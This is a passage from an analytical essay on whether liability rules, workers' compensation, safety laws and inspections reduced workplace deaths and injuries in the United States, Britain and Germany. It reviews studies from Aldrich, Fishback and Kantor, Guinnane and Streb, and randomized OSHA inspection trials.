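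Spence, a former chief statistician at Britain's workplace safety regulator, applied the method to the 1974 act that reorganised British safety law. Deaths at work fell by 3.5 percent a year in the 1960s, and the death rate fell by 4.8 percent a year between 1974 and 2019. If the earlier pace had continued for those 45 years, the rate would have fallen by about 80 percent. It fell by 88 percent, which suggests that about nine-tenths of the fall would have happened without the act.

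Spence also compared Britain with other countries. Death rates in France, Japan, Canada, Spain and Poland fell by 4.2 to 4.7 percent a year over broadly similar periods, so little about Britain's decline was unusual. Spence still thinks the act helped, especially with non-fatal injuries. But Britain had safety laws before 1974, and the other countries had their own. The comparison therefore tests the effect of the 1974 act and cannot show what would have happened without any safety law.

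The main problem with using trend breaks to judge laws is that governments often pass laws because deaths are already changing. Aldrich reports that the injury rate in American manufacturing rose from 12.0 to 15.2 per million hours between 1960 and 1970 as the economy expanded, and that rising injuries created the political pressure for OSHA. Accidents tend to increase in booms, partly because firms hire inexperienced workers. Davies and Jones estimate that major injuries in Britain are 11 to 12 percent more frequent in a boom than in a recession. A law passed at the peak of a boom could therefore appear to work even if it had no effect. A law can also get credit for a change that was already under way. For example, American railways were fitting automatic couplers before Congress required them in 1893.

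Changes in record-keeping, like the switch to a full count of American workplace deaths in 1992, can also look like breaks in the trend. The Boston Fed points out that new safety rules can lead firms to report injuries they used to ignore. The recorded injury rate may then rise while the true rate falls.

A better method compares states that changed their laws at different times. Suppose a state adopts workers' compensation and its death rate falls from 60 to 50, while the rate in a neighbouring state without the law falls from 58 to 52. The neighbour's fall of 6 is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, so the law's estimated effect is the other 4. National booms and new inventions affect both states, so they largely cancel out.

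This comparison works only if the two states would have followed the same trend without the law. They might not have, if the first state acted because its deaths were rising unusually fast or because its employers were already becoming more careful. Researchers can check whether the states moved together in earlier years, but that does not guarantee that they would have continued to. The comparison will understate the effect if a manufacturer redesigns a machine for the first state and sells it in both. If a law takes years to have its full effect, deaths in states that adopted it early will still be falling because of it, so comparing later adopters with those states makes the law look less effective than it is.

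With random assignment, we don't need to know why a law or an inspection came when it did. If an agency picks firms to inspect at random, they should be similar on average to those it doesn't inspect. Otherwise, inspectors tend to visit firms that have just had a bad year, many of which would have improved anyway.

The main problem with choosing firms for inspection by lottery is that it measures only the effect of being inspected. The possibility of inspection may make every firm more careful, which a comparison of inspected and uninspected firms would miss. Deaths are also too rare for most such studies. At the 2019 American private-sector rate of about 4 per 100,000 workers, 1,000 firms with 100 workers each would have about four deaths a year, far too few to detect a 10 percent reduction. Researchers therefore usually count injuries, which firms can fail to report. Legislatures don't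 assign liability rules at random, so random assignment is more useful for studying inspections than lawsuits.

### When law shapes technology and wages

One objection to all these attempts to separate law from technology is that legal pressure can direct invention. Aldrich describes how a small group of regulators, workers and managers began campaigning in the 1880s for better brakes and couplers on freight cars. In response, George Westinghouse adapted his passenger air brake for long freight trains in about 1887. No federal law yet required this brake, but regulators had pressed for it, so technology should not get all the credit. Aldrich also reports that machinery makers developed safer designs after liability and compensation laws raised the cost of accidents. Technology from the Bureau of Mines, a federal research agency, made coal mine explosions less common.

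If laws often prompted such inventions, studies that treat technology and law as competing explanations give law too little credit. This objection is plausible, but Aldrich's evidence is a sequence of events, which does not show how many of the inventions would have appeared anyway. A stronger test would compare invention for hazards that the new laws made expensive with invention for hazards that the laws did not affect.

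Law also affects the wage premium. As workers' compensation became more generous, workers needed less extra pay to accept dangerous jobs. Costa and Kahn think this held down the rise in the premium that they measured. Employers still paid for the danger, but more of the money went to insurers and less to wages. A small wage premium therefore doesn't show that employers have little reason to prevent accidents, because the law may have replaced one incentive for safety with another.

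## Did making employers pay reduce deaths at work?

Around 1900, an American employer could expect to pay about half a year's wages for a worker's death. By 1921, most states had raised that to about two years' wages or more. Deaths on railways and in factories probably fell as a result, but deaths in coal mines seem to have risen. In Germany, which made accident insurance compulsory in 1884, the recorded accident rate kept rising for more than twenty years. The results differ mainly because employers controlled some hazards better than others, and because preventing accidents did not always lower a firm's insurance bill.

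### What families could recover around 1900

Under negligence law, an employer had to provide a safe workplace, sound equipment, competent fellow workers and proper warnings. An injured worker had to prove that the employer had failed in one of these duties and that the failure had caused the injury. Even then, the employer could use any of three defences: contributory negligence (the worker's own carelessness), the fellow-servant rule (a colleague's fault) and assumption of risk (a known danger). *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) gives the example of a miner hurt by a falling roof, who would get nothing if another miner had propped it badly.

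Landes and Posner have argued that these rules were good for safety because workers who knew a job was dangerous could ask for higher pay, and the fellow-servant rule gave workers a reason to report careless colleagues. Their argument depends on courts applying the rules cheaply and accurately, but few cases reached court. In Minnesota in 1909–1910, families and employers settled 89 percent of fatal cases out of court. A lawsuit could take four years, and the witnesses usually worked for the employer and feared losing their jobs.

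The law still influenced who got paid. Stonega, a Virginia coal company, paid all 52 injured workers to whom its lawyers thought it might be liable, but only 34 of the 80 to whom they thought it was not liable.

State commissions surveyed the families of men killed at work. Across the samples that Fishback and Kantor collected, about 44 percent of families received nothing from the employer. The average payment, including those families, was 56 percent of one year's earnings. A dead worker's lost future wages were worth ten to twenty years' pay, so employers paid about 3 to 6 percent of the loss. In a Pennsylvania sample, two-thirds of families had accident expenses larger than the employer's payment.

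The size of the payments is better evidence that the courts were failing than the number of families who received nothing. Surveys at the time attributed between 0.2 and 48 percent of accidents to employers, so even a perfect negligence system would have left more than half of the victims unpaid. But a family with a good claim should have recovered most of the lost wages, and in three of four samples fewer than 1 percent of families received more than four years' earnings.

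### The laws that raised the cost of an accident

Some states first tried employers' liability statutes, which limited one or more of the three defences but still required the worker to prove negligence. In 1908, Congress passed the Federal Employers' Liability Act for interstate railways. It abolished the fellow-servant rule and allowed workers who had been partly careless to receive reduced damages instead of nothing. Aldrich estimates that a worker's death cost a railway perhaps $200 before the Act and $2,000 after it. Fishback notes in a history of workers' compensation that railway workers still have to prove negligence.

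The state compensation laws of the 1910s went further by requiring compensation regardless of fault. Under New Jersey's 1911 law, a widow with two children received 45 percent of her husband's wage for up to 300 weeks, plus $100 for the funeral. Fishback and Kantor (2000) calculate in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* that for a worker on the average wage this was worth $1,840, or about two and a half years' earnings. In 1915 surveys, only 2.9 percent of bereaved families in Ohio and 9.4 percent in Connecticut received nothing.

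| State | Families paid nothing before the law | Average payment before, in years' earnings | Payment under the first compensation law, in years' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 61% | 0.58 | 2.3 |
| Minnesota | 22% | 1.12 | 2.4 |
| Pennsylvania | 53% | 0.34 | 2.4 |

Payments for lesser injuries rose too. In Wisconsin, employers paid injured workers about 25 cents for every $100 of wages in 1906 and 82 cents in 1913, after the compensation law. Fishback and Kantor estimate that, counting all injuries, the new system was 1.7 to 4 times as generous as the old one.

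Employers recovered some of this money by paying lower wages. By one of Fishback and Kantor's estimates, coal miners' hourly earnings fell by 1.72 cents for every extra cent of benefits they could expect, enough to cover the employer's insurance. Lumber workers' wages fell by about as much as their expected benefits rose, or somewhat less, while wages in the unionised building trades did not fall. This helps explain why many employers supported the laws. They still saved money on every injury they avoided.

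### Factories and railways

The economist James Chelius published the first statistical test in 1976. He used death certificates from 26 states between 1900 and 1940 to count deaths caused by machinery other than motor vehicles. About 87 percent of these deaths happened at work. He divided each state's deaths by its labour force and compared the result with the national rate. After allowing for state safety regulations, he found that both employers' liability statutes and compensation laws reduced deaths.

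Fishback and Kantor doubt that the size of the labour force is a good measure of how many people worked near dangerous machines. If one state's factories mechanised faster than the nation's, its death rate would rise whatever its law. David Buffum reanalysed the same data in 1992 with more controls, including the shares of workers in mining, in railways and in large firms. In some versions, the reduction under workers' compensation became smaller, and he could not rule out that it was zero. When he used the states' own reports of industrial deaths, deaths appeared to rise after the laws. Fishback and Kantor attribute much of that rise to fuller reporting, because the states' reporting rules differed and may have changed over time. On balance, the evidence suggests that the laws reduced deaths in factories, but nobody has a reliable estimate of by how much.

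Both available studies of railways credit federal liability law with improving safety. Buffum found that it reduced accidents. Lars Stole, in a 1992 paper that Schwartz describes, credited the 1908 Act with saving as many as 32,000 railway workers' lives over 72 years, or about 440 a year. That is a large claim for an unpublished paper, and the Act's effect is hard to test because it applied to all interstate railways at once. Congress also passed a series of equipment rules for railways in the same years, though Aldrich thinks their combined effect was small.

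Schwartz interviewed risk managers at two large railways and became convinced that the Act had led to significant safety efforts. For example, when workers began to claim for hearing loss, railways responded with measures to protect their hearing. One company tested noise levels at its work sites and required ear protection at the loud ones.

### Why deaths rose in coal mines

Price Fishback studied coal mining in 23 states from 1903 to 1930. After allowing for state mining regulations, coal prices, cutting machines, strikes and days the mines were open, he found that death rates were 20 percent higher under employers' liability statutes and 28 percent higher under workers' compensation. A 20 percent increase meant one more death a year for every 965 miners. Buffum put together a separate sample and found increases of 25 and 19 percent.

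Fishback and Kantor think workers' compensation laws made miners less careful. Mine owners paid many miners by the ton, so a miner who stopped to prop up the roof earned less that day. Under negligence law, a miner who skipped the props and got hurt could expect little or nothing, but under workers' compensation he would receive a share of his wages. Only one in fifty to one hundred accidents was fatal, so miners deciding whether to set another prop were mostly risking lesser injuries, for which they would collect the benefits themselves.

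Mine owners had more reason than before to prevent roof falls, but few cheap ways to do it. A supervisor might need a whole day to visit sixty miners, who worked in separate underground "rooms". A factory foreman could probably see sixty workers in two hours, and a guard on a saw protected workers even when no foreman was there. Many mine owners therefore found it cheaper to pay the claims.

This explanation fits the rise in deaths under both kinds of law, since liability statutes could also help miners who had been partly careless. But nobody measured whether miners set fewer props. Fishback and Kantor also acknowledge that mines may simply have reported deaths more fully. In an earlier version of the study, the increase was small and statistically uncertain in compensation states without a state-run insurance fund. Carelessness among miners does not obviously explain this difference, because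 they received benefits whoever the insurer was.

### Modern estimates of deaths and injuries

Later studies mostly find that when states raise benefits, workers report more non-fatal injuries. Some of the additional injuries may be real and caused by moral hazard, but Schwartz thinks the increase comes from workers being more willing to claim. Deaths are a better test because they are hard to invent or hide.

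Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, estimated that deaths at work would rise by over 20 percent without workers' compensation. They combined a 1982 survey of workers with a new federal count of deaths at work. That count covered every such death outside farming from 1981 to 1985 and gave more than 400 death rates by state and industry (Viscusi and Moore, 1991, *Worker Learning and Compensating Differentials*). Earlier national data had varied only by industry, which made it hard to compare deaths with benefits that varied by state.

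Schwartz gives a larger figure for the same two economists' work, reporting that workers' compensation reduces deaths by about 33 percent. That figure comes from a book they published in 1990, not from the 1989 article. The article's percentage is the increase in deaths without compensation, while Schwartz's is the reduction with it. If 100 deaths would become 120 without compensation, then compensation prevents 20 out of 120, or 17 percent, so the gap between the two estimates is wider than the original percentages suggest. The book may contain a higher estimate, or Schwartz may have turned "a third more deaths without compensation" into "a third fewer with it", in which case the reduction would be 25 percent.

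Whichever figure is right, it is an extrapolation, because every state had workers' compensation by 1948. The economists could compare states with more and less generous compensation, but could not observe a state with none.

### Whose accidents set the premium

Most employers bought insurance against compensation claims, so their incentive to prevent accidents depended on how insurers set premiums. In the 1920s, American insurers usually based premiums on an industry's national accident record, adjusted for the benefits each state required. They then adjusted some firms' premiums based on an inspection or past claims. Fishback and Kantor describe this last step, experience rating, as less accurate than the comparisons between industries. Aldrich reports that small companies paid essentially the same premium whatever their accident rate, and that the new laws had little effect on them.

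Insurers would have found it hard to rate small firms even if they had tried. Fishback and Kantor put the risk of death in manufacturing at about 2 per 1,000 workers a year. At that rate, a workshop with 20 workers would have one death every 25 years on average, so an insurer could not tell from its record whether the owner was careful or lucky. Preventing accidents would also have saved little money. New Jersey's 1911 benefits cost about $8.81 per worker a year. A factory with 1,000 workers that prevented a third of its accidents would have reduced these payments by about $2,900 a year, roughly the wages of four workers. With the same reduction, the workshop would have saved less than $60 a year, even if its premium had followed its record exactly.

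Employers' insurance premiums are large, totaling $26 billion in 2001, according to Econlib's *What's Keeping American Workers Safe?*. But a company can sometimes lower its premium without making anyone safer, by listing workers under safer jobs than the ones they do. In *The Wages of Irregular Tasks*, Makowsky and Bacon (2023) found evidence in federal accident investigations that firms often do this. When states raised benefits, which makes insurance more expensive, employers paid workers more for the risk of dying on tasks outside their official duties.

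### Germany's accident insurance associations

Germany is the clearest example of what happens when employers pay for accidents as a group. *Incentives that Saved Lives* (Guinnane and Streb, 2012) reconstructs the first thirty years of the German system from government archives and annual reports.

An 1871 law had made railways strictly liable for accidents, but mine and factory workers who sued still had to prove that their employer was at fault, and few could. The 1884 law replaced these lawsuits with compulsory insurance. A permanently disabled worker received two-thirds of his last earnings, and a widow received 20 percent of her husband's. Employers in each industry had to join a mutual association, which paid the benefits and divided the cost among its members. By 1914, 68 associations covered 9.2 million workers.

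The system compensated workers reliably, but recorded accidents more than doubled, to 9.7 per 1,000 workers in 1914. Minor accidents account for the increase, and Guinnane and Streb distrust those figures because minor injuries such as bruises were recorded inconsistently. Serious non-fatal accidents fell by about half between the mid-1890s and 1914. The death rate also fell, but slowly. Guinnane and Streb's trend implies a drop of about 10 deaths per 100,000 workers over 28 years, and their figures for each industry suggest that the rate was still nearly 80 per 100,000 in 1914.

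Guinnane and Streb attribute the slow progress to the way associations shared costs. Each association sorted workplaces into risk classes and charged a firm according to its wage bill and the average risk of its class, so the firm's own accidents hardly affected what it paid. If a firm paid 1 percent of its association's costs, an accident that cost 5,000 marks added only 50 marks to its bill, and the other members paid the remaining 4,950. A firm that spent 1,000 marks to prevent that accident would have lost money. It could reduce its contribution more reliably by employing fewer people. In this respect the new system was worse than private insurance before 1884, when insurers had taken a firm's own accident record into account.

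The classes were crude, and in the 1880s the average association had fewer than seven. In 1897, the association for smelters and rolling mills in the Rhineland and Westphalia gave non-iron smelters and gun-drillers the same risk figure of 35, although according to its own statistics the figure was 25 for the smelters and 56 for the gun-drillers. The law allowed associations to charge dangerous firms more and safe firms less, but they rarely did. One board said discounts would bring a flood of applications and cause resentment.

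The national regulator, the Imperial Insurance Office, pressed for more classes. In 1900, it wanted the smelting association to have 26 but offered to accept 13. The association chose seven, then moved to 33 in 1910. But the regulator also weakened incentives by requiring associations, from 1896, to calculate risk from all their accidents since the system began. A steelworks that installed safer machines in 1910 was therefore still paying for accidents from the 1880s.

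Because premiums did so little, the regulator increasingly relied on safety rules. The associations could require particular precautions, inspect firms and fine those that disobeyed. Many precautions were simple. In 1890, the regulator counted 731 cases in which gears, mostly uncovered, had injured workers and 269 in which workers had got caught in drive belts. It urged the associations to require covers and railings. Fines were small, averaging 51 marks per million marks of wages in 1913. But the share of contributions spent on writing and enforcing the rules, mostly on inspectors' salaries, nearly doubled between 1900 and 1914.

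Guinnane and Streb followed each association over time and removed changes common to all of them in a given year. An association might hire inspectors because its accidents were rising, which would make inspectors look useless or harmful. The researchers therefore used only policy changes they could predict from the association's size and outstanding claims in the previous period. They estimated that 10 percent more spending on enforcement reduced deaths by 1.5 percent and serious accidents by 1.8 percent, and that 10 percent more risk classes reduced deaths by 7.9 percent and serious accidents by 12.2 percent.

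The result for enforcement is more convincing than the result for the number of classes. It also appears in simpler year-by-year comparisons, whereas the number of classes has no clear relationship with deaths in those comparisons. Guinnane and Streb acknowledge that their method predicts changes in the classes only weakly. The average number of classes rose almost fourfold between 1885 and 1914. If each 10 percent increase had cut deaths by 7.9 percent, deaths should have fallen much further than they did, unless the work was becoming more dangerous for other reasons. The published version, *Incentives That (Could Have) Saved Lives* (Guinnane and Streb, 2015), keeps the main conclusion that accidents would have fallen earlier and further if the associations had used their rules and premiums more consistently.

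### Safety First

In the United States, large companies began to treat accidents as an engineering problem, in what became known as the "Safety First" movement. They set up safety departments, put guards on machines and formed committees of workers and managers to look for hazards. The Roots of Progress, drawing on Aldrich's book about the movement, describes how engineers designed machines that would not start without their guards and power levers that turned a machine off if someone bumped into them. Insurers inspected factories and published safety advice. Companies also trained new workers carefully, after one steel company found that employees in their first 30 days had accidents at twelve times its average rate.

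Injury rates fell sharply at the companies and industries that took part. Injuries per million hours worked fell from 80.8 in 1907 to 9.7 in 1939 in steel, from 97.0 in 1909 to 4.3 in 1939 in cement, and from 43.2 in 1912 to 1.9 in 1937 at the chemical company DuPont. Shorter hours and lower staff turnover explain part of the decline. Allowing for both, Aldrich estimates that safety technology and practices reduced injury rates by 3.7 percent a year between 1926 and 1945, or by about half over the period.

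It is harder to say how much of this effort came from the new laws. U.S. Steel and DuPont started their safety programmes before the laws took effect, and big companies had the most to lose from bad publicity. Journalists and reformers were exposing conditions in the steel mills at the time. The reformer Crystal Eastman documented 526 deaths at work in one year in the county around Pittsburgh, and William Hard wrote a popular article called "Making Steel and Killing Men".

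The timing of the fall in steel injuries suggests that publicity helped reduce them. The industry's injury rate averaged 44.1 in 1910–1913, 45 percent below its 1907 level, but Pennsylvania, the state Eastman had studied, did not pass a compensation law until 1915. However, 1907 was a boom year, when accidents tend to be frequent, and companies may have acted early because they expected the laws.

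Labour relations also motivated employers, though workers rarely demanded safer workplaces. Only eleven of the more than 50,000 strikes in the building and coal trades in the last two decades of the nineteenth century were directly about safety. Workers often resisted new safety rules and equipment at first. Their disputes with employers were more often over payment after an accident. Fishback lists friction with workers and fear of large jury awards among employers' reasons for wanting to replace negligence law. Carnegie's steel company and International Harvester, which made farm machinery, set up their own compensation schemes before any law required them, possibly to attract and keep good workers.

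Small firms improved less than large ones, but this doesn't show whether cost or publicity mattered more, because large companies faced more of both pressures. They often paid their own claims instead of buying insurance, so they kept all the savings from preventing an accident, and they were the companies newspapers wrote about. Cost more easily explains why safety work spread to less prominent industries, such as cement, and why it continued through the 1920s and 1930s, long after the exposés. Publicity probably helped start the programmes at a few famous companies, while compensation costs gave many others a reason to copy them and keep them going.

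## Did safety laws and inspectors reduce deaths at work?

The federal coal mine act of 1969 probably saved many lives, and the railway equipment act of 1893 may have too. State laws before 1930 were often weak, partly because employers helped to write them. The evidence on OSHA, which has covered most other American workplaces since 1971, is mixed. Inspections prevent some injuries at the firms OSHA visits, but it reaches fewer than 1 in 100 workplaces a year. The best studies also measure injuries rather than deaths.

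### State mine and factory laws before 1930

Pennsylvania passed the first state coal mine safety law in 1869, and the other main coal states followed between 1872 and 1912. Massachusetts passed its factory safety law in 1877 and provided for inspectors two years later. By 1930, 40 of the 48 states had a factory inspection law, though Tennessee and West Virginia never appointed regular inspectors.

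In *The Irony of Reform*, Fishback (2006) examined whether large employers had weakened these laws. They did have influence. In 1909, factories with more than 500 workers were less than 2 percent of all factories but employed about a quarter of factory workers. If large employers had mainly obstructed reform, we would expect states where they were common to have acted later, passed fewer rules and spent less on enforcement. If reformers had imposed the laws on large employers, or if those employers had wanted rules that would burden smaller rivals, we would expect the same states to have acted sooner.

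States with larger factories adopted factory inspection sooner. Among states without it, those whose average factory had about five more workers were about a quarter more likely to adopt it in any given year. States with stronger unions did not adopt it sooner, which fits the idea that large manufacturers wanted the laws in order to raise their rivals' costs. But Fishback cannot rule out that reformers imposed the laws on the manufacturers.

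In coal mining, large employers seem to have been more obstructive. States with larger mines passed their first mining laws no sooner or later than other states, but they spent less on enforcement. For every 36 additional workers in the average mine, states spent 64 cents less per miner on inspection, in 1967 dollars. For comparison, most states spent less than $2 per miner in 1902. The difference could arise because one large mine is cheaper to inspect than several small ones, but other evidence also suggests obstruction. A committee dominated by large operators produced Colorado's 1913 mining law, which largely required what those operators already did. Inspectors earned so little that some took jobs with coal companies for 50 to 100 percent more.

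State authorities also enforced the mining laws mostly against workers. Miners were the defendants in 159 of West Virginia's 163 prosecutions in 1910. Pennsylvania prosecutors brought 489 cases between 1908 and 1911, 392 of them against mine workers and only 27 against superintendents. Ohio collected $400 in fines in 1911 under a new law that supposedly had strong penalties.

Even so, in earlier research Fishback found that three kinds of coal mining rule clearly reduced accidents: those requiring foremen to visit workplaces more often, miners to use safer explosives, and miners to stop riding on coal cars. Fishback and Aldrich both found that accident rates were lower where states spent more on mine inspection, so employers who kept those budgets small probably caused more deaths.

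Chelius and Buffum found no clear effect of inspection budgets on deaths in other industries. Factories far outnumbered mines, and inspectors usually came only after a complaint. In 1911, New York City had 47 building inspectors for 50,000 buildings. That year, a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory killed 146 garment workers. Survivors reported that a stairway door had been locked, in violation of the factory rules, and the fire escape ended at the second floor.

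A weak safety law could make it harder for injured workers to win in court. In 1902, Washington State's Supreme Court ruled that workers who reported a danger and were told to carry on had not accepted the risk. Employers then helped pass a 1903 law under which inspectors could certify a workplace as safe. Some lower courts used these certificates to deny workers damages, until the Supreme Court ruled that a missing safeguard was negligence with or without a certificate.

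### Automatic couplers and air brakes

The Railway Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required interstate railways to use air brakes and automatic couplers, which lock when two cars meet. Before automatic couplers, a brakeman joining two freight cars had to step between them, guide a metal link into a socket and drop in a pin. Air brakes let the driver slow the whole train from the engine, so brakemen no longer had to walk along the roofs to turn hand brakes.

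Aldrich's figures show that the annual death rate from coupling fell by 95 per 100,000 trainmen, or 55 percent, between 1889 and 1901. The total death rate for train crews fell by 117, so coupling accounts for about four-fifths of the improvement. The new equipment is a more likely main cause than more careful crews or better-managed companies, because those should have reduced deaths from other causes more.

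The law's effect is less clear, because railways were already fitting the equipment. A coupler helps only if the next car has a matching one, and freight cars travelled over many companies' lines. The law therefore probably helped mainly by making the slower companies catch up.

### Federal coal mine laws

In 1907, a mine explosion in Monongah, West Virginia, killed more than 350 people. Congress created the Bureau of Mines in response in 1910, but until 1941 the Bureau had no enforcement powers and could only do research, investigate accidents and give advice. Deaths from mine explosions fell from an average of 477 a year in 1906–1910 to fewer than 3 in 1991–1995. The CDC credits better ventilation, and explosives and electrical equipment that do not ignite methane. Mines also began to spread crushed rock over coal dust to stop it from catching fire.

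The Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969 was much stronger. It set mandatory standards for all coal mines, gave inspectors more power, and required at least four inspections a year at every underground mine. Coal mining's death rate was about half as high in 1971–1975 as in 1966–1970. *Injury Trends in Mining*, from the federal mine safety regulator MSHA, shows the rate falling from 0.20 deaths per 200,000 hours worked in 1970 to 0.07 in 1977. Since 200,000 hours is about a year's work for 100 people, that is a drop from roughly 200 to 70 deaths a year per 100,000 full-time miners.

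MSHA's counts for all kinds of mining show when progress stalled and resumed:

| Years | Average deaths per year, all mining | Change from previous five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–1955 | 690 | −35% |
| 1956–1960 | 550 | −20% |
| 1961–1965 | 449 | −18% |
| 1966–1970 | 426 | −5% |
| 1971–1975 | 322 | −24% |
| 1976–1980 | 254 | −21% |
| 1981–1985 | 174 | −31% |

Part of the fall in deaths in the 1950s came from machines replacing miners, which left fewer people at risk. MSHA credits safer machines as well as laws for the long decline. A growing share of coal also came from strip mines, which are safer than underground mines. But these changes had been under way for decades, so they do not easily explain why the death rate halved just after the act.

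An explosion that killed 78 miners at Farmington, West Virginia, in 1968 prompted Congress to pass the act. Those deaths were less than 4 percent of all mining deaths in 1966–1970, so the absence of a similar disaster afterwards would explain little of the fall in deaths. The act probably caused a substantial part of the fall, though the timing alone is not enough to determine how much.

Recorded injuries in mining rose from about 22,000 a year in 1966–1970 to 41,000 in 1976–1980, while deaths fell by 40 percent. Recorded injuries most likely rose because mines reported them more fully under the new laws, so the increase is not good evidence that the laws failed.

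In 1977, Congress passed a broader act that also covered other mines. The CDC reports that deaths in metal and mineral mining fell by a third between 1976–1980 and 1981–1985, though the recession of the early 1980s may have contributed.

### Why early studies of OSHA found so little

OSHA issued about 4,400 standards soon after it opened in 1971, most of which concerned safety rather than disease. Some were trivial or bizarrely detailed, such as one that set the thickness of handrails and another that required ranchers to provide portable toilets for cowboys. In 1976, inspectors made more than 90,000 visits but found a serious hazard on only 7 percent of them.

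*OSHA's Role in Promoting Occupational Safety and Health* (Leeth, 2012) calculates that at the end of the 1970s, ignoring the rules had an expected cost of about $4 a year for a typical firm. The firm had less than a 1 percent chance of being inspected each year, and an inspection led to about two citations, with an average fine of no more than $200 each.

Most studies of OSHA's first decade found little or no effect. The political scientist John Mendeloff used the relationship between injuries and economic conditions before 1970 to predict manufacturing injury rates for 1970–1975. The actual rates were no lower than predicted. Richard Butler studied deaths and found no sign that they had fallen faster after OSHA's creation, whether or not he allowed for other causes.

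Studies of the 1980s disagreed more. Viscusi estimated that OSHA's inspections had reduced injuries serious enough to make someone miss a day's work by 1.5 to 3.6 percent. Wayne Gray and John Scholz found that an inspection that led to a fine reduced injuries at the plant by 22 percent over four years. In a separate study, they estimated that OSHA had reduced manufacturing injuries by 10 to 16 percent overall, mostly by frightening firms that inspectors had not visited. The economist Robert Smith objected that a fall that large would have been obvious in the national figures. Gray and Scholz had also studied unusually large and dangerous plants.

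In *Abolishing OSHA* (1995), Kniesner and Leeth argued that Congress should close the agency. They combined Viscusi's estimate with Gray and Scholz's result for plants that had been fined, and concluded that OSHA had reduced injuries by no more than 4.6 percent. They valued this reduction at up to $3.6 billion a year, compared with the $11 billion a year that firms spent to comply.

They also argued that deaths had been falling before OSHA existed, and suggested that OSHA might even have slowed progress. In their figures, the death rate fell from 6.8 per 100,000 in 1970 to 3.5 in 1993, while the fall between 1947 and 1970 was 70 percent larger. The earlier fall was larger in absolute terms only because the rate started much higher. In percentage terms, the rate fell by about 45 percent in the 23 years before 1970 and 49 percent in the 23 years after. This does not show that OSHA helped, but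 it is no reason to think it did harm.

Kniesner and Leeth (2000), in *Workplace Safety Policy*, give further reasons for doubt:

- On average, inspectors reached a typical worker's workplace only every 75 years, and a hazardous one every 13.
- Fines were tiny beside the extra wages that employers already paid for dangerous work.
- More than 40 percent of deaths at work were transport accidents, and about 17 percent were assaults or suicides. Safety inspections can do little about either.
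- OSHA has no authority over the self-employed, who made up 9 percent of the workforce but suffered about 20 percent of the deaths.
- Quebec spent over four times as much per worker on prevention as OSHA, with no better results.

OSHA's limited reach is a strong reason to expect it to have only a small effect on total deaths. The comparison of fines with wages is less convincing, because workers can demand extra pay only for dangers they know about. Kniesner and Leeth's own main example is a thermometer factory in Brooklyn whose workers breathed mercury fumes. OSHA fined the factory $1,400 in 1981 and ordered it to remove the hazard. Five years later it still had no proper ventilation, so both OSHA and the labour market had failed to protect its workers.

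### Evidence from inspections chosen by lottery

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries, which a California programme had chosen at random for inspection, with 409 similar ones between 1996 and 2006. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of workers' compensation claims by 26 percent, with no sign of lower sales or fewer jobs.

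The Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* explains that the study's researchers did not have the list from which California had drawn the firms, so they had to find their own comparison group. This means the study is not a true experiment, and the Department rates the evidence as moderate. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes the result more credible.

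If injuries are 9.4 percent lower in each of five years, they are also 9.4 percent lower over the whole period. Leeth instead adds up the five yearly reductions and describes the result as a 47 percent reduction. Leeth's argument that the national effect is small is more convincing. If inspectors visit 1 percent of workplaces a year and each visit works for five years, about 5 percent of workplaces benefit at any time. A 9.4 percent reduction at those workplaces would lower total injuries by less than half a percent. This calculation leaves out firms that become safer because they fear an inspection.

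A federal programme provided a better test between 2001 and 2010, when OSHA used a lottery to decide which of the most dangerous workplaces to inspect. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) uses records for 13,251 of these workplaces to estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 percent.

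The researchers found a weaker effect in the analysis they had planned in advance. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, reports that being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 percent over four years. For the workplaces that inspectors visited, the reduction was 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries per workplace. If inspections had no effect, chance would still produce a difference this large about 7 percent of the time, so the foundation calls the finding suggestive. The estimate may be too low because inspectors also visited 24 percent of the workplaces that had not been chosen. For the 9 percent estimate, the researchers used a longer period and tried to correct for those visits.

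The inspections look cheap even on the lower estimate of serious injuries prevented. Each cost OSHA about $3,400, so the agency spent roughly $1,400 to $4,300 per injury prevented, not counting what firms spent on improvements.

Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, used the same federal programme differently, comparing workplaces just above and just below the injury-rate cutoff for OSHA's main inspection list. The two groups were much alike, but those above the cutoff faced more inspections. Li and Singleton also found that inspections reduced serious injuries. The effect was clearest in manufacturing and weaker in health services (Maxwell School, 2019).

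| Study | Workplaces | Injuries after an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Gray and Scholz | Large US plants, 1979–1985 | 22% fewer over four years, if fined |
| Levine and colleagues | 818 in California, 1996–2006 | 9.4% fewer |
| Johnson and colleagues | Dangerous US workplaces, 2001–2010 | 9% fewer over five years |
| Arnold Ventures, on the same programme | 13,251 | 4% fewer over four years |

None of these studies measures deaths, which are too rare to study this way. The effect on injuries is a poor guide to the effect on deaths, because serious injuries and deaths often have different causes. For example, a safer way to lift patients in a nursing home prevents many back injuries but few deaths.

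OSHA could probably prevent more injuries with the same number of inspectors. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict which workplaces would improve most after a visit, and estimated that inspecting those would have prevented up to twice as many injuries. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. The researchers put the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, published in The Regulatory Review. These estimates come from past data, and firms might behave differently once they learned how OSHA chose which ones to inspect.

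### Publicity about violators

In 2009, OSHA began to issue press releases about firms fined more than $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. A firm fined slightly more than the cutoff is probably no more dangerous than one fined slightly less, but only the first gets the bad publicity. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compared what happened at other workplaces near firms just above the cutoff with what happened at those near firms just below it.

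Publicity had a large effect. After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace's violations, similar workplaces within about three miles had 73 percent fewer violations and also fewer injuries. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

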